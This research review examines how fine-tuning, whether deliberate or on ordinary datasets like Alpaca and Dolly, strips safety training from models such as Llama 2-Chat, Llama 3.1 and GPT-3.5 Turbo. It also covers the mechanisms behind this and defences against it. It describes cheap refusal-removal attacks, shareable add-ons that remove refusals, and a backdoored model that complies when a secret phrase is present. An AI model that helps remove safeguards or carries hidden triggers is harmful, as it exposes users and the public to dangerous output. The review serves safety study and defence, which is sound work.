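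The cost for a model of this size fell by less than the drop from $200 to $2.50 suggests, because Lermen's figure was an upper limit that included making the training examples, while Volkov reused examples from the earlier projects and counted only computing. Computing time did fall, though, and anyone who already has suitable examples pays only for that. The model's abilities again declined very little. Volkov also warns that the success rate counts attempts to answer, so a model could score high while producing gibberish, although the answers looked reasonable on a casual reading.

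In February 2026 Microsoft reported that very little further training removed the safety behaviour of 15 newer open models, from developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba.

None of those 15 has more than 20 billion parameters, and the largest open models are now far bigger. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that fine-tuning and running such models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and conclude that the risk at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Their paper, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, is a joint document of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Their point limits the "$200" headline, but only as to who can afford the work. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 commentary in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, cites a demonstration of targeted refusal removal on Kimi K2, a model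 with around a trillion parameters, but cautions that removal at that scale is uncertain and can degrade a model's performance.

### Which reading of the label fails

Calling Llama 2-Chat "aligned" does not mean it will keep refusing requests after other people change its weights. This is settled, because the experiments cover all three model sizes, several groups found the same thing, and the effects are far too large for flaws in the judging to explain.

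The same experiments support the weaker reading, that the model is safe as shipped, fairly well. Before the fine-tuning, Llama 2-Chat complied with none of 200 requests in one test and seriously complied with one of 330 in another. Someone who downloads Meta's checkpoint, doesn't change the weights and asks a plain harmful question in English can expect a refusal. Microsoft likewise says its results don't mean current alignment methods are ineffective, since those methods meaningfully reduce harmful outputs in many real deployments.

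A model's "aligned" label can't be assumed to hold for its derivatives. If a company offers a product "built on Llama 2-Chat", later fine-tuning may have removed Meta's safety training, so the buyer needs a test of the final weights to know whether the product still refuses anything.

The researchers chose examples that would remove refusals, so these results don't show that every change to the weights destroys safety. Most people who fine-tune a model have other goals. Qi and colleagues ran separate experiments on fine-tuning with ordinary task data.

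Fine-tuning can also undo the safety training of a model whose weights are not public. Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service on one such model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. As far as they know, they never triggered OpenAI's screening of training data. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses this result to argue that restricting the release of weights does not address the more fundamental vulnerability, which exists wherever a developer lets customers fine-tune.

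This is convincing as a diagnosis, since the same fine-tuning undid the safety training of both models, but less persuasive as an argument about what to do. OpenAI can screen training data more strictly, test the fine-tuned model or close an account, and Qi and colleagues told the company about their findings before publishing so that it could respond. Meta can't do any of this for a copy on somebody else's computer. Lermen and colleagues stress that a developer can't recall published weights if they later prove dangerous.

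### "Only someone intent on misuse would do this"

Removing safety training in this way is deliberate sabotage, and a hospital or shop that deploys Llama 2-Chat has no reason to train it on harmful examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, although it regards highly motivated malicious actors as a concern. This kind of sabotage does not affect an organisation that takes its checkpoint straight from the developer and never changes it.

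Only one person has to remove the safety training, because a single modification can, as Tse and colleagues point out, give many users a model with compromised safeguards. Sharing the modification takes little effort. Volkov describes an add-on file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone with a copy of Llama 3 could attach to remove the refusals at once. People who use such a file don't need $200 or any training examples.

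Developers were already publishing models without guardrails before these experiments. Gade and colleagues compared BadLlama with one of them, WizardLM-uncensored, a derivative of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 published on Hugging Face. WizardLM-uncensored refused 13.26% of the 520 public requests on the first attempt, more than BadLlama but far fewer than Llama 2-Chat. The same paper lists similar derivatives of Vicuna, Falcon and other sizes of Llama 2. By Volkov's count, somebody published a high-quality version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 without refusals 20 days after Meta released the model.

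Versions with the safety training removed still circulate on the same public repositories as the originals, according to *Guardrails Under Test*. The commentary reports a pilot test in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, using one plain question at a time and no jailbreak. Somebody had deliberately removed the safety training from two of the models, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

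Someone who downloads a build like this may not intend to misuse it. Llama 2-Chat refused some harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and a user annoyed by those refusals could easily choose an "uncensored" derivative and deploy it to customers. It is unclear how often this happens.

Hosting platforms can take such models down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but determined users can still get the model if someone has kept a copy or uploaded it elsewhere.

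## Alpaca and Dolly: safety lost through ordinary fine-tuning

A company usually fine-tunes a chat model for a routine job, such as answering customers or summarising records. Because its training data contains nothing harmful, it may expect the model to keep refusing harmful requests as before. Alongside their experiments with harmful examples, Qi and colleagues tested this expectation using benign fine-tuning, meaning fine-tuning on ordinary task data by someone who does not want to weaken safety.

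### One pass over a public dataset

Alpaca, from Stanford University, and Dolly, from the software company Databricks, are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on each of them for one pass, with the officially recommended settings, and did the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They tested the resulting models on the 330 requests from their harmful fine-tuning experiments, and again counted a response as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the worst grade.

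| Model | Dataset | Harmful-compliance rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

Llama-2-7b-Chat gave a seriously harmful answer to one of the 330 requests before it was fine-tuned on Alpaca, and to 53 afterwards. This damage was unintended, though much smaller than that from fine-tuning on ten deliberately harmful examples, which had raised the number to 165.

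The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset comes with its own system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of every conversation. For each dataset, the researchers used the same prompt before and after training, so the prompt can't explain the increase. Training Llama-2-7b-Chat to discuss images with a third dataset, LLaVA-Instruct, also raised its rate, from zero to 18.8%.

Requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected, so a developer who tried only a few questions about violence could easily miss the change. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally did more damage, but the 16.1% figure came from following the official recipe rather than from carelessness.

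Qi and colleagues give the hypothetical example of someone turning an aligned model into a chatbot for high school students. That person "may overtrust the model's initial alignment" and take no precautions, and the chatbot could then produce harmful content unrelated to its job. They would be making the familiar mistake of trusting a derivative because of the original model's label.

Arguably, nobody needs to train Llama 2-Chat on Alpaca, since the model already follows instructions. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that the earlier experiments never measured whether the training had improved anything. When they repeated the Alpaca run, the model did not get better at following instructions, so a sensible developer would not keep it.

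They therefore chose tasks with a measurable benefit. Fine-tuning the same Llama 2 model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, raised its share of correct answers from 20.3% to 33.4%, so someone would have a reason to deploy the fine-tuned model. Its compliance with 400 plainly worded harmful requests rose from 2.75% to 11.0%, averaged over three training runs. The researchers chose those requests from four categories where fine-tuned models tend to fail, so 11.0% overstates the average risk.

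### A hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger safety losses in a later experiment, reported in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on only 100 examples from Alpaca or Dolly. Beforehand, they also made two extra-safe versions of each model, one trained to refuse using 256 safety examples and the other using about 10,000.

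| Starting checkpoint | Compliance before | After 100 Alpaca examples | After 100 Dolly examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, as Meta released it | 6.2% | 75.4% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 with 256 safety examples | 0.0% | 85.7% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 with 10,000 safety examples | 0.0% | 59.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5, as Alibaba released it | 7.3% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 with 256 safety examples | 0.0% | 72.4% | 79.6% |
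| Qwen2.5 with 10,000 safety examples | 0.0% | 67.5% | 67.8% |

The paper's most striking result, a rise from 0% to 85.7%, comes from a model that the researchers had aligned themselves, so it reflects their short course of refusal training more than Meta's work. But the developers' own checkpoints also lost most of their refusals. The extra safety training produced a perfect starting score, but little of that safety lasted. In three of the four comparisons, the version with 256 safety examples ended up more than five points worse than the model without them.

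These figures are several times higher than those of Qi and colleagues, although the test requests come from their benchmark. The judge was different and counted any unsafe answer, and the training was much rougher. It went over the data five times instead of once, with larger steps and much smaller batches. Llama 3.1's score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, and with 5,000 examples it fell to 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Any developer who checked the model would notice that something had gone wrong.

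Guo and colleagues also tried LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of changing all the weights. After 100 Alpaca examples, the released Llama 3.1 complied with only 2.4% of the harmful requests, fewer than before. After 5,000 examples it complied with 44.8%, while its MMLU score was still 65.3%. This worries me more than the collapse after 100 examples, because LoRA is popular and the loss of safety barely shows in the ability scores. Qwen2.5 lost little of its safety after the same 5,000 examples, complying with 9.1% of the requests.

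Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also leave a model's safety almost unchanged. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small instruct models on a cleaned version of Alpaca as a control for another experiment. Afterwards, the models' average harm scores on 520 plain harmful requests were between 1.00 and 1.13, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). One of the three was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same checkpoint that lost most of its refusals in the rougher training.

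### Why the measured loss varies so much

The training data accounts for some of the variation. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama 2 model on three datasets and tested it on 400 requests. Compliance rose from 2.75% to 11.0% after training on school maths, and to 36.25% after training on OpenOrca, a large general instruction dataset, though the OpenOrca result comes from a single run. After training on medical conversations, compliance fell slightly, from 4.5% to 3.05%.

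Medical data isn't always harmless, however. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, put 5,000 harmful questions to Llama 3. It complied with 4.4% of them before fine-tuning, 15.3% after training on a medical dataset, and 4.1% after training on a dataset on Singaporean culture instead. The researchers then had another language model rewrite the medical answers as neatly itemised lists with the same meaning. After training on these, Llama 3 complied with 4.5% of the questions. A developer could not have predicted these results from the subject of the data alone.

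The effect also depends on the starting model. The same medical dataset took Mistral from 16.0% to 41.2% and Qwen2 from 4.1% to 11.1%. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues made 235 variants of four instruct models, using the two conversation datasets behind Zephyr. Google's Gemma lost the most safety, Llama was comparatively stable, and Qwen improved slightly. Results varied most for Mistral, which had no specific safety training.

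They also found that LoRA and a similar add-on method generally did less harm to safety than methods that leave the model unchanged and train only an artificial prompt to put before the user's words. This is surprising because a trained prompt seems like the smaller intervention.

The measured safety of a fine-tuned model also depends on the test. One of the maths-trained Llama 2 models complied with 0.26% of requests on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520, and with 11.0% of the 400 requests that Lyu and colleagues had collected. Its developer could truthfully report either number. Jailbreaks made a larger difference for Llama 3. After the medical training, it complied with 15.3% of plain harmful questions, but with 95.8% when Li and colleagues added jailbreaks. Before the training, the rate with jailbreaks was 36.7%.

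### What a 32% starting rate means

In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller increase. They fine-tuned five instruct models on four narrow tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic, with 9,000 examples for each task. Average harmful compliance rose from 32.21% to 39.91%, but results varied considerably by model. The smallest Qwen2.5 model went from 41% to 51%, while Z.AI's GLM-4-9B stayed close to 23%.

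The starting figure is more surprising than the increase. By the paper's main measure, the checkpoints it calls the original aligned models complied with about a third of harmful requests before anyone had fine-tuned them. Taken at face value, this would mean that "aligned" is inaccurate even for a model as released.

But the judge is probably responsible for most of it. The main judge, a small moderation model, put the starting rate of Qwen2.5-7B at about 32%. A second judge, a newer general-purpose model, flagged 56 of 2,400 answers from the same model, or 2.3%. If the second judge is right, wrongly flagging 30% of harmless answers would be enough for the first to produce a rate of about 31%. Guo and colleagues measured 7.3% for the released Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on a different test, which also suggests that 32% is much too high.

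The second judge is also an imperfect reference, because it was given only the answers and not the requests, so it could have passed a bare "yes" that was harmful in context. Such answers may well become more common after training on tasks with one-word answers. The second judge flagged 56 answers as harmful before fine-tuning and 80 after, an increase of one percentage point, whereas the main judge's rate for the same model rose by about 11 points.

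I would treat the 32% as evidence of how researchers use the word "aligned", not as evidence that a third of harmful requests succeed on aligned models. Wang and colleagues used the word for their starting models, which had an average failure rate of 32%, because it referred to the checkpoints' place in the experiment, before fine-tuning. In the experiments above, models described as aligned have starting failure rates from 0% to 41%. A deployer therefore needs both the starting rate and the increase, measured on the same test.

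### The same training, different scores

Repeating the same experiment can give a different result. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on Alpaca and Dolly. They ran each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples. They then tested the resulting models with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests.

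Harmful compliance rose in every combination, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, one copy of a Llama model trained on Dolly complied with 73% of the requests and another, trained with the same data and settings, complied with 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. Someone comparing two fine-tuning methods with one run each could mistake a gap like this for a real advantage of one method.

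Repeated tests of the same fine-tuned model also gave different scores, because chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness. The scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. In one example, a model scolded the user for a racist request on one attempt and wrote the racist text on another. A single safe result is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a fine-tuned model than for the original.

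Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. In these model families, a name without "Instruct" refers to the pre-trained text predictor. If the links are correct, the models had little safety training to lose, and some of the rise in compliance may reflect text predictors learning to answer questions. That would make the measured size of the safety loss unreliable, but it would not affect the finding about random seeds, which comes from comparing the fine-tuned models with one another.

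The nine-point gap is larger than the average increase of 7.7 points in *SafeGene*. That average covers 20 combinations of model and task, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the result for any one combination could easily have been different.

### When narrow training changes more than refusals

All these tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, but fine-tuning can change other behaviour too. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write insecure code and found that it then gave misaligned answers to a range of unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Fraser and colleagues place this experiment between harmful and benign fine-tuning. The data taught a bad habit, so the experiment doesn't show what a clean maths or medical dataset would do, but it does show that training on a narrow task can change behaviour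 well outside that task. A developer who retested only the fine-tuned skill, or only refusals, could miss such a change.

### Adding safety examples

The most obvious remedy is to include some refusals in the training data. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca alone raised its rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. When Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into Alpaca, the rate was 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000. The safety examples reduced the rate by about a third at best, and adding more soon stopped helping.

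Lyu and colleagues got much better results by adding 2,483 safety examples to the maths training of Llama 2. Compliance with the 400 direct requests fell from 11.0% to 0.25%. But those requests resemble the safety examples, as most are single sentences asking for something harmful. The researchers therefore wrote 100 requests that begin like a school maths problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages dangerous behaviour. The original Llama 2 complied with at most 4 of them. The versions fine-tuned with the safety examples complied with 12 to 14 when training and testing used the same prompt format.

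All 100 requests end with variations on one harmful task, so 12 to 14% isn't a general failure rate. The result does show that the added refusals covered harmful requests written as long word problems worst, and a maths tutor will receive long word problems all day.

Developers can also use safety training to repair a model after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring compliance with harmful requests back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 after training on 5,000. Almost any developer could do this. However, the repaired model's safety is no more durable than it was before. In the same study, models that started at 0% compliance lost most of their refusals in the next round of benign fine-tuning, so a developer would have to repeat the repair after each update.

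A score of 0% also needs a second check because, as Fraser and colleagues note, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score and be useless. Exam-style benchmarks are poor at detecting this because they rarely contain harmless requests that sound dangerous.

*SafeGene* is meant to make repeated repairs easier. Wang and colleagues built a safety add-on once for each model, then adjusted its strength for every fine-tuned version using 64 harmful and 64 ordinary examples. As scored by the main judge, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 39.91% to 28.44%, below its level before fine-tuning, while task accuracy stayed at 90%. The second judge's count of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80 to 11. Both judges found that the repair worked, though they differed on the level of harmful compliance. The add-on works only between models with compatible architectures,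 and the tests covered single questions, not longer conversations.

### Changing the prompt template

Another remedy is free and involves the template that surrounds each question to a chat model. The template may include a safety prompt, an instruction to be helpful but avoid harmful content. Developers commonly use the same template in training and deployment, since a mismatch could hurt performance.

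Lyu and colleagues found that this habit makes the safety loss worse. When they included Meta's safety prompt in both the maths training and the test, Llama 2's compliance with the 400 requests rose from zero to 18.08%. When they added the prompt only for the test, compliance was 1.08%. The model then solved 30.0% of the maths problems, down from 33.5%, so it kept most of the benefit of training. Training for a shorter time gave a worse balance between safety and maths performance.

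The remedy also worked on other models and datasets, though less completely. With it, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 4.5% of the requests, compared with 27.0% when the safety prompt was present throughout and 0.75% before fine-tuning. Llama 2 complied with 5% of the disguised maths requests.

The safety prompt isn't stored in the model's weights. A company that runs its own chatbot can put the prompt in front of every conversation, but if it publishes the fine-tuned checkpoint, other people can leave it out. Without the prompt, the same maths-trained model complied with 11.0% of the requests.

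A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers has more control. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's service, the model's harmful-compliance score went down. The service's log included a safety evaluation, so OpenAI had probably added protection since the experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Outsiders can't tell what OpenAI did, or whether the protection acts during training or when the model answers.

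### Retesting the fine-tuned model

None of these remedies is reliable enough to replace testing. Qi and colleagues recommend a safety test after every fine-tuning run, and say that models that fail should not be deployed. This is the most useful precaution for a developer acting in good faith, because it checks the weights that people will use.

The test has to be broader than a standard set of plain questions. The maths-trained Llama 2 would have passed if tested only on AdvBench. Plain questions alone would also have missed most of the damage that medical training did to Llama 3. Taraghi and colleagues advise checking each category of harm separately, because an average can hide a sharp decline in one of them. Fraser and colleagues recommend repeated measurements at every setting users can change. They acknowledge that this is expensive, and a small company adapting a free model may well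 not do it.

Retesting protects someone less if they download a derivative from a stranger. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. On the ordinary test, its harmfulness rate was 4.2%, close to the original model's 1.8%. With the phrase added to the same requests, the rate was 63.3%.

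## Experiments on why safety training is easily lost

Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly can make a model more willing to help with fraud or malware, even though it teaches the model nothing about either. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) groups the existing explanations into those about how training changes the model's weights and those about how its outputs shift.

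How much an "aligned" label can mean depends partly on why safety training is lost. A better training method could make the label more informative if the loss comes from the way developers currently do safety training, but if it comes from fine-tuning itself, no label on an original checkpoint can cover the models fine-tuned from it.

### The opening words decide the answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose a pre-trained model, when asked how to get into a neighbour's locked house, starts with "Sure" 70% of the time and "I cannot" 30% of the time. It nearly always gives instructions after "Sure" and declines after "I cannot", because text with those openings usually continues that way. Safety training could make this model look safe by cutting the chance of "Sure" to 1% and changing nothing else, so that the model complies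 about 1% of the time. But if later training raised the chance of "Sure" to 50%, the model would comply about half the time, because safety training didn't change what it writes after "Sure".

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this pattern shallow safety alignment. They looked for it in Llama 2-Chat and Gemma, both with 7 billion parameters. The researchers took 330 harmful requests, paired each with a harmful answer, and compared the chat model with its pre-trained version at every position $k$ in the answer. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

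$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$, and the sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next. $D_k$ is zero where the two models make identical predictions. In both families, $D_k$ was far higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the pre-trained model would.

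The opening words of an answer also had a large effect on models without safety training. The pre-trained Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Llama 2-Chat, which has safety training, complied with 42.1% of the requests when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

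Standard safety training does little to change how a model behaves later in an answer. People who write example answers don't begin a harmful one and then break off to refuse. In RLHF, the reward depends on the model's own answers, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalise.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that a model has little to learn from the later words of a refusal, because even a pre-trained model can predict them fairly well once the refusal has begun. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the probability of the correct next token rose sharply after the first few positions, to around 0.5. Their proof assumes a probability close to 1, so it describes an idealised case. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that the training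 signal concentrates on the positions that determine whether a response is harmful and vanishes beyond them. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason: early tokens receive more of the training signal because they influence every later prediction.

The shallowness of safety training could explain why harmful fine-tuning works so fast. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The training changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens most.

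Fine-tuning on harmless data may do similar damage by accident. Chat training makes a model very confident in openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the examples in a summarising dataset start straight with the summary. This mismatch forces large corrections to the opening tokens, and Qi and colleagues hypothesise that these corrections also disturb the refusal openings. Ten updates on SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations with summaries, raised Llama 2-Chat's compliance from 1.5% to 22.1%, and more than 600 updates raised it only to 25.5%. This early rise fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

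### Deepening the training and protecting the opening

If shallowness is the problem, deeper safety training should help. Qi and colleagues tested this by training Llama 2-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the example answer started with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. They also mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model helpful. After this training, the KL divergence was much higher at later positions. When the model was given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, its compliance rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, while its AlpacaEval win rate dropped only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

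A second remedy acts during later fine-tuning. The researchers added a penalty for moving predictions of the first five tokens away from those of the original chat model, with a much weaker penalty for later tokens. They combined this with a warm-up, in which the first ten updates start very small and grow. The table shows the rate of harmful compliance after fine-tuning. The original Llama 2-Chat had a rate of 1.5%.

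| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary training | Warm-up only | Penalty only | Penalty and warm-up | Deepened model, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% | 55.2% |
| SAMSum (summaries) | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% |

On harmful examples, the penalty clearly accounted for most of the effect, but its position also mattered. An equally weak penalty on all tokens left compliance at 86.2%. A strong penalty on all tokens cut compliance to 0.5%, but a model trained on school maths with that penalty solved only 2.1% of the problems, compared with 41.7% after ordinary training. These results are the best evidence that the opening tokens have a special role.

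The penalty helped less with benign fine-tuning. On SAMSum, warm-up alone removed nearly all the damage, while the penalty alone removed almost none. Warm-up is a routine training setting, so a developer could have avoided most of the safety loss without making the summaries worse. This result is consistent with the idea that oversized corrections early in training do the harm, but it doesn't show that they do it at the opening tokens. Gemma lost almost no safety on any of the three harmless datasets, so the evidence about benign fine-tuning comes from Llama 2-Chat alone.

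The deepened model kept its refusals well after fine-tuning on harmless data but still complied with 55.2% of requests after harmful fine-tuning. Depth therefore helps but doesn't make safety training permanent. The comparison also lacks a control model trained on 256 ordinary refusals, which would show how much of the benefit comes from depth and how much from extra safety training.

Later work confirms that developers can change the depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much safety training lowers the log-probability of unsafe tokens. Changing the order and staging of the training raised the average reduction at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. If those are natural logarithms, the training made a typical unsafe token about 8,000 times less likely, compared with about 27 times before the change. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model assesses the conversation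 before it makes a decision, and the training changes its predictions mostly around that decision instead of at the first token. Both results concern hostile prompting rather than later fine-tuning.

### Why unrelated training should be harmless, and isn't

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, look at the weights instead of the words. They begin with a null model, a deliberately simple picture in which nothing connects the new task with safety. A language model with $n$ weights is a point in a space of $n$ dimensions, and fine-tuning moves that point. Safety depends on only a few directions in the space. If the new task is unrelated to safety, its update should point in a random direction, and the expected loss of safety is

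$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta u] \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)$$

Here $\Delta u$ measures how much less likely the safe answers become, and $\eta$ is the length of the move. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's safe answers are to movement in each direction, and $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is the sum of those sensitivities. Since $n$ is in the billions, the expected $\Delta u$ is tiny unless the sensitivities are enormous. If 1,000 of 7 billion directions mattered for safety, they would account on average for one seven-millionth of the squared length of a random move.

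Fine-tuning evidently moves models along safety-sensitive directions much more than chance would predict. In the Alpaca and Dolly experiments, fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples could remove most of a model's refusals, and the damage varied greatly with the dataset. Springer and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroys its safety, while removing a random 3% has a negligible effect.

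The simplest explanation is that the updates for many tasks point partly along those directions from the start. Springer and colleagues allow for this, but they concentrate on updates that at first avoid the sensitive directions almost completely, as several proposed defences try to ensure. The best direction for the new task changes as the weights change, so training that starts out avoiding the sensitive directions can later move the weights along them.

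The paper's main result depends on three conditions: most of the safety depends on a few sharply sensitive directions, the first update barely moves the model along them, and the curvature of the new task's loss bends the training path toward them. Under these conditions, the drift into the sensitive directions grows in early training with at least the square of training time $t$. The loss of safety grows with the square of the drift, and therefore with $t^4$, so doubling the training time would multiply the loss of safety by about 16.

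The experiments test only part of this theory. In two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers confirmed that a few directions hold most of the sensitivity. They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score that measures how far the weights moved along those directions. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated harmless datasets from harmful ones and from bad medical or financial advice, but it did not do this reliably with LoRA.

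The experiments did not measure the bending because that would have taken too much computation, so the fourth-power law remains untested. The overlap score is calculated from the finished weight changes, so a developer could use it as a warning before a safety test, but not before fine-tuning.

Springer and colleagues conclude that fragility is "an intrinsic geometric property" of this kind of training and that better data cannot fix it. This claim is stronger than their evidence supports. They write that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but their results include two exceptions. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.2-3B had a harm score of 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either SAMSum or school maths. The proof applies only when the three conditions hold, and how often they hold in practice is unknown.

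### A few conflicting examples or general drift

Another possibility is that a handful of examples cause most of the loss of safety. In this explanation, called gradient conflict, some harmless-looking examples push the weights in directions that make the model less safe. If this is right, a developer could remove those examples and fine-tune safely on the rest.

Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, starting from the same three checkpoints as in their other experiments. They used two published methods to rank the Alpaca examples by conflict, then compared the 100 lowest-ranked examples with 100 random ones.

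| Starting checkpoint | 100 random examples | Lowest conflict, first method | Lowest conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Meta released it | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing low-conflict examples reduced harmful compliance in five of the six comparisons and raised it in the sixth. Even the lowest rate was above 50%. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the loss of safety is, but that general drift from any fine-tuning is enough to cause it.

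They find that the damage occurs late in the model's computation. In the fine-tuned model, a signal favouring refusal still builds from layer to layer, but a stronger signal favouring compliance overtakes it. They call this a routing failure, meaning that the model still detects the harm but no longer refuses in response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly finds that a model's internal assessment of safety persists while it writes an answer, and *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour without erasing it.

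Some of the evidence for routing is weaker than it looks. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But the final layer is the last step before the output, so this copies most of the decision too. Guo and colleagues also made the fine-tuned models start their answers with a refusal phrase, which cut compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% for one version and from 59.6% to 2.1% for another. They take this as a sign that the safety knowledge survived, but the same method worked on the pre-trained Llama 2, which had no safety training.

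The results in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, published by Wang, Zhang and colleagues in May 2026, make individual examples look much more important. They defined a "danger direction" as the change in a model's weights from training on harmful data, and a "safety direction" as the change from safety training. When they fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on benign data, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction.

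Safety did not decline in proportion to this movement. For Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights covered most of the distance, then dropped below 1 even though the movement had slowed. A developer who tested the model partway through training could therefore get a reassuring result shortly before the drop. The danger direction may partly reflect ordinary question-and-answer training, because the researchers trained on the harmful data in the same way as on Dolly but used a preference method for the safety direction.

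Each training example $z$ then gets a risk score. If $u_z$ is the direction in which one update on that example would move the weights, the score is in essence

$$s(z) = \langle u_z, V_{\text{danger}} \rangle - \langle u_z, V_{\text{safety}} \rangle$$

where $\langle \cdot,\cdot \rangle$ measures how far two directions agree. Wang and colleagues drew five sets of 1,000 examples, from the highest scores to the lowest, and trained a separate model on each. On Dolly, with one version of the danger direction, the riskiest set left Llama 3.1 8B Instruct complying with 79.8% of harmful requests and the safest set with 4.7%. For Qwen3-8B the rates were 71.3% and 2.6%, and for Llama 2-Chat 45.3% and 0.4%. All of these examples came from a dataset that a filter for toxic text would pass.

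The ranking methods may explain much of the apparent contradiction between these results and those of Guo and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also tried the two earlier methods that Guo and colleagues had used, on the same Llama model and the same Alpaca dataset. The examples those methods ranked safest left compliance at 26.7% and 38.9%, compared with 0.4% for those the new score ranked safest. Guo and colleagues may therefore have tested examples that were not especially safe.

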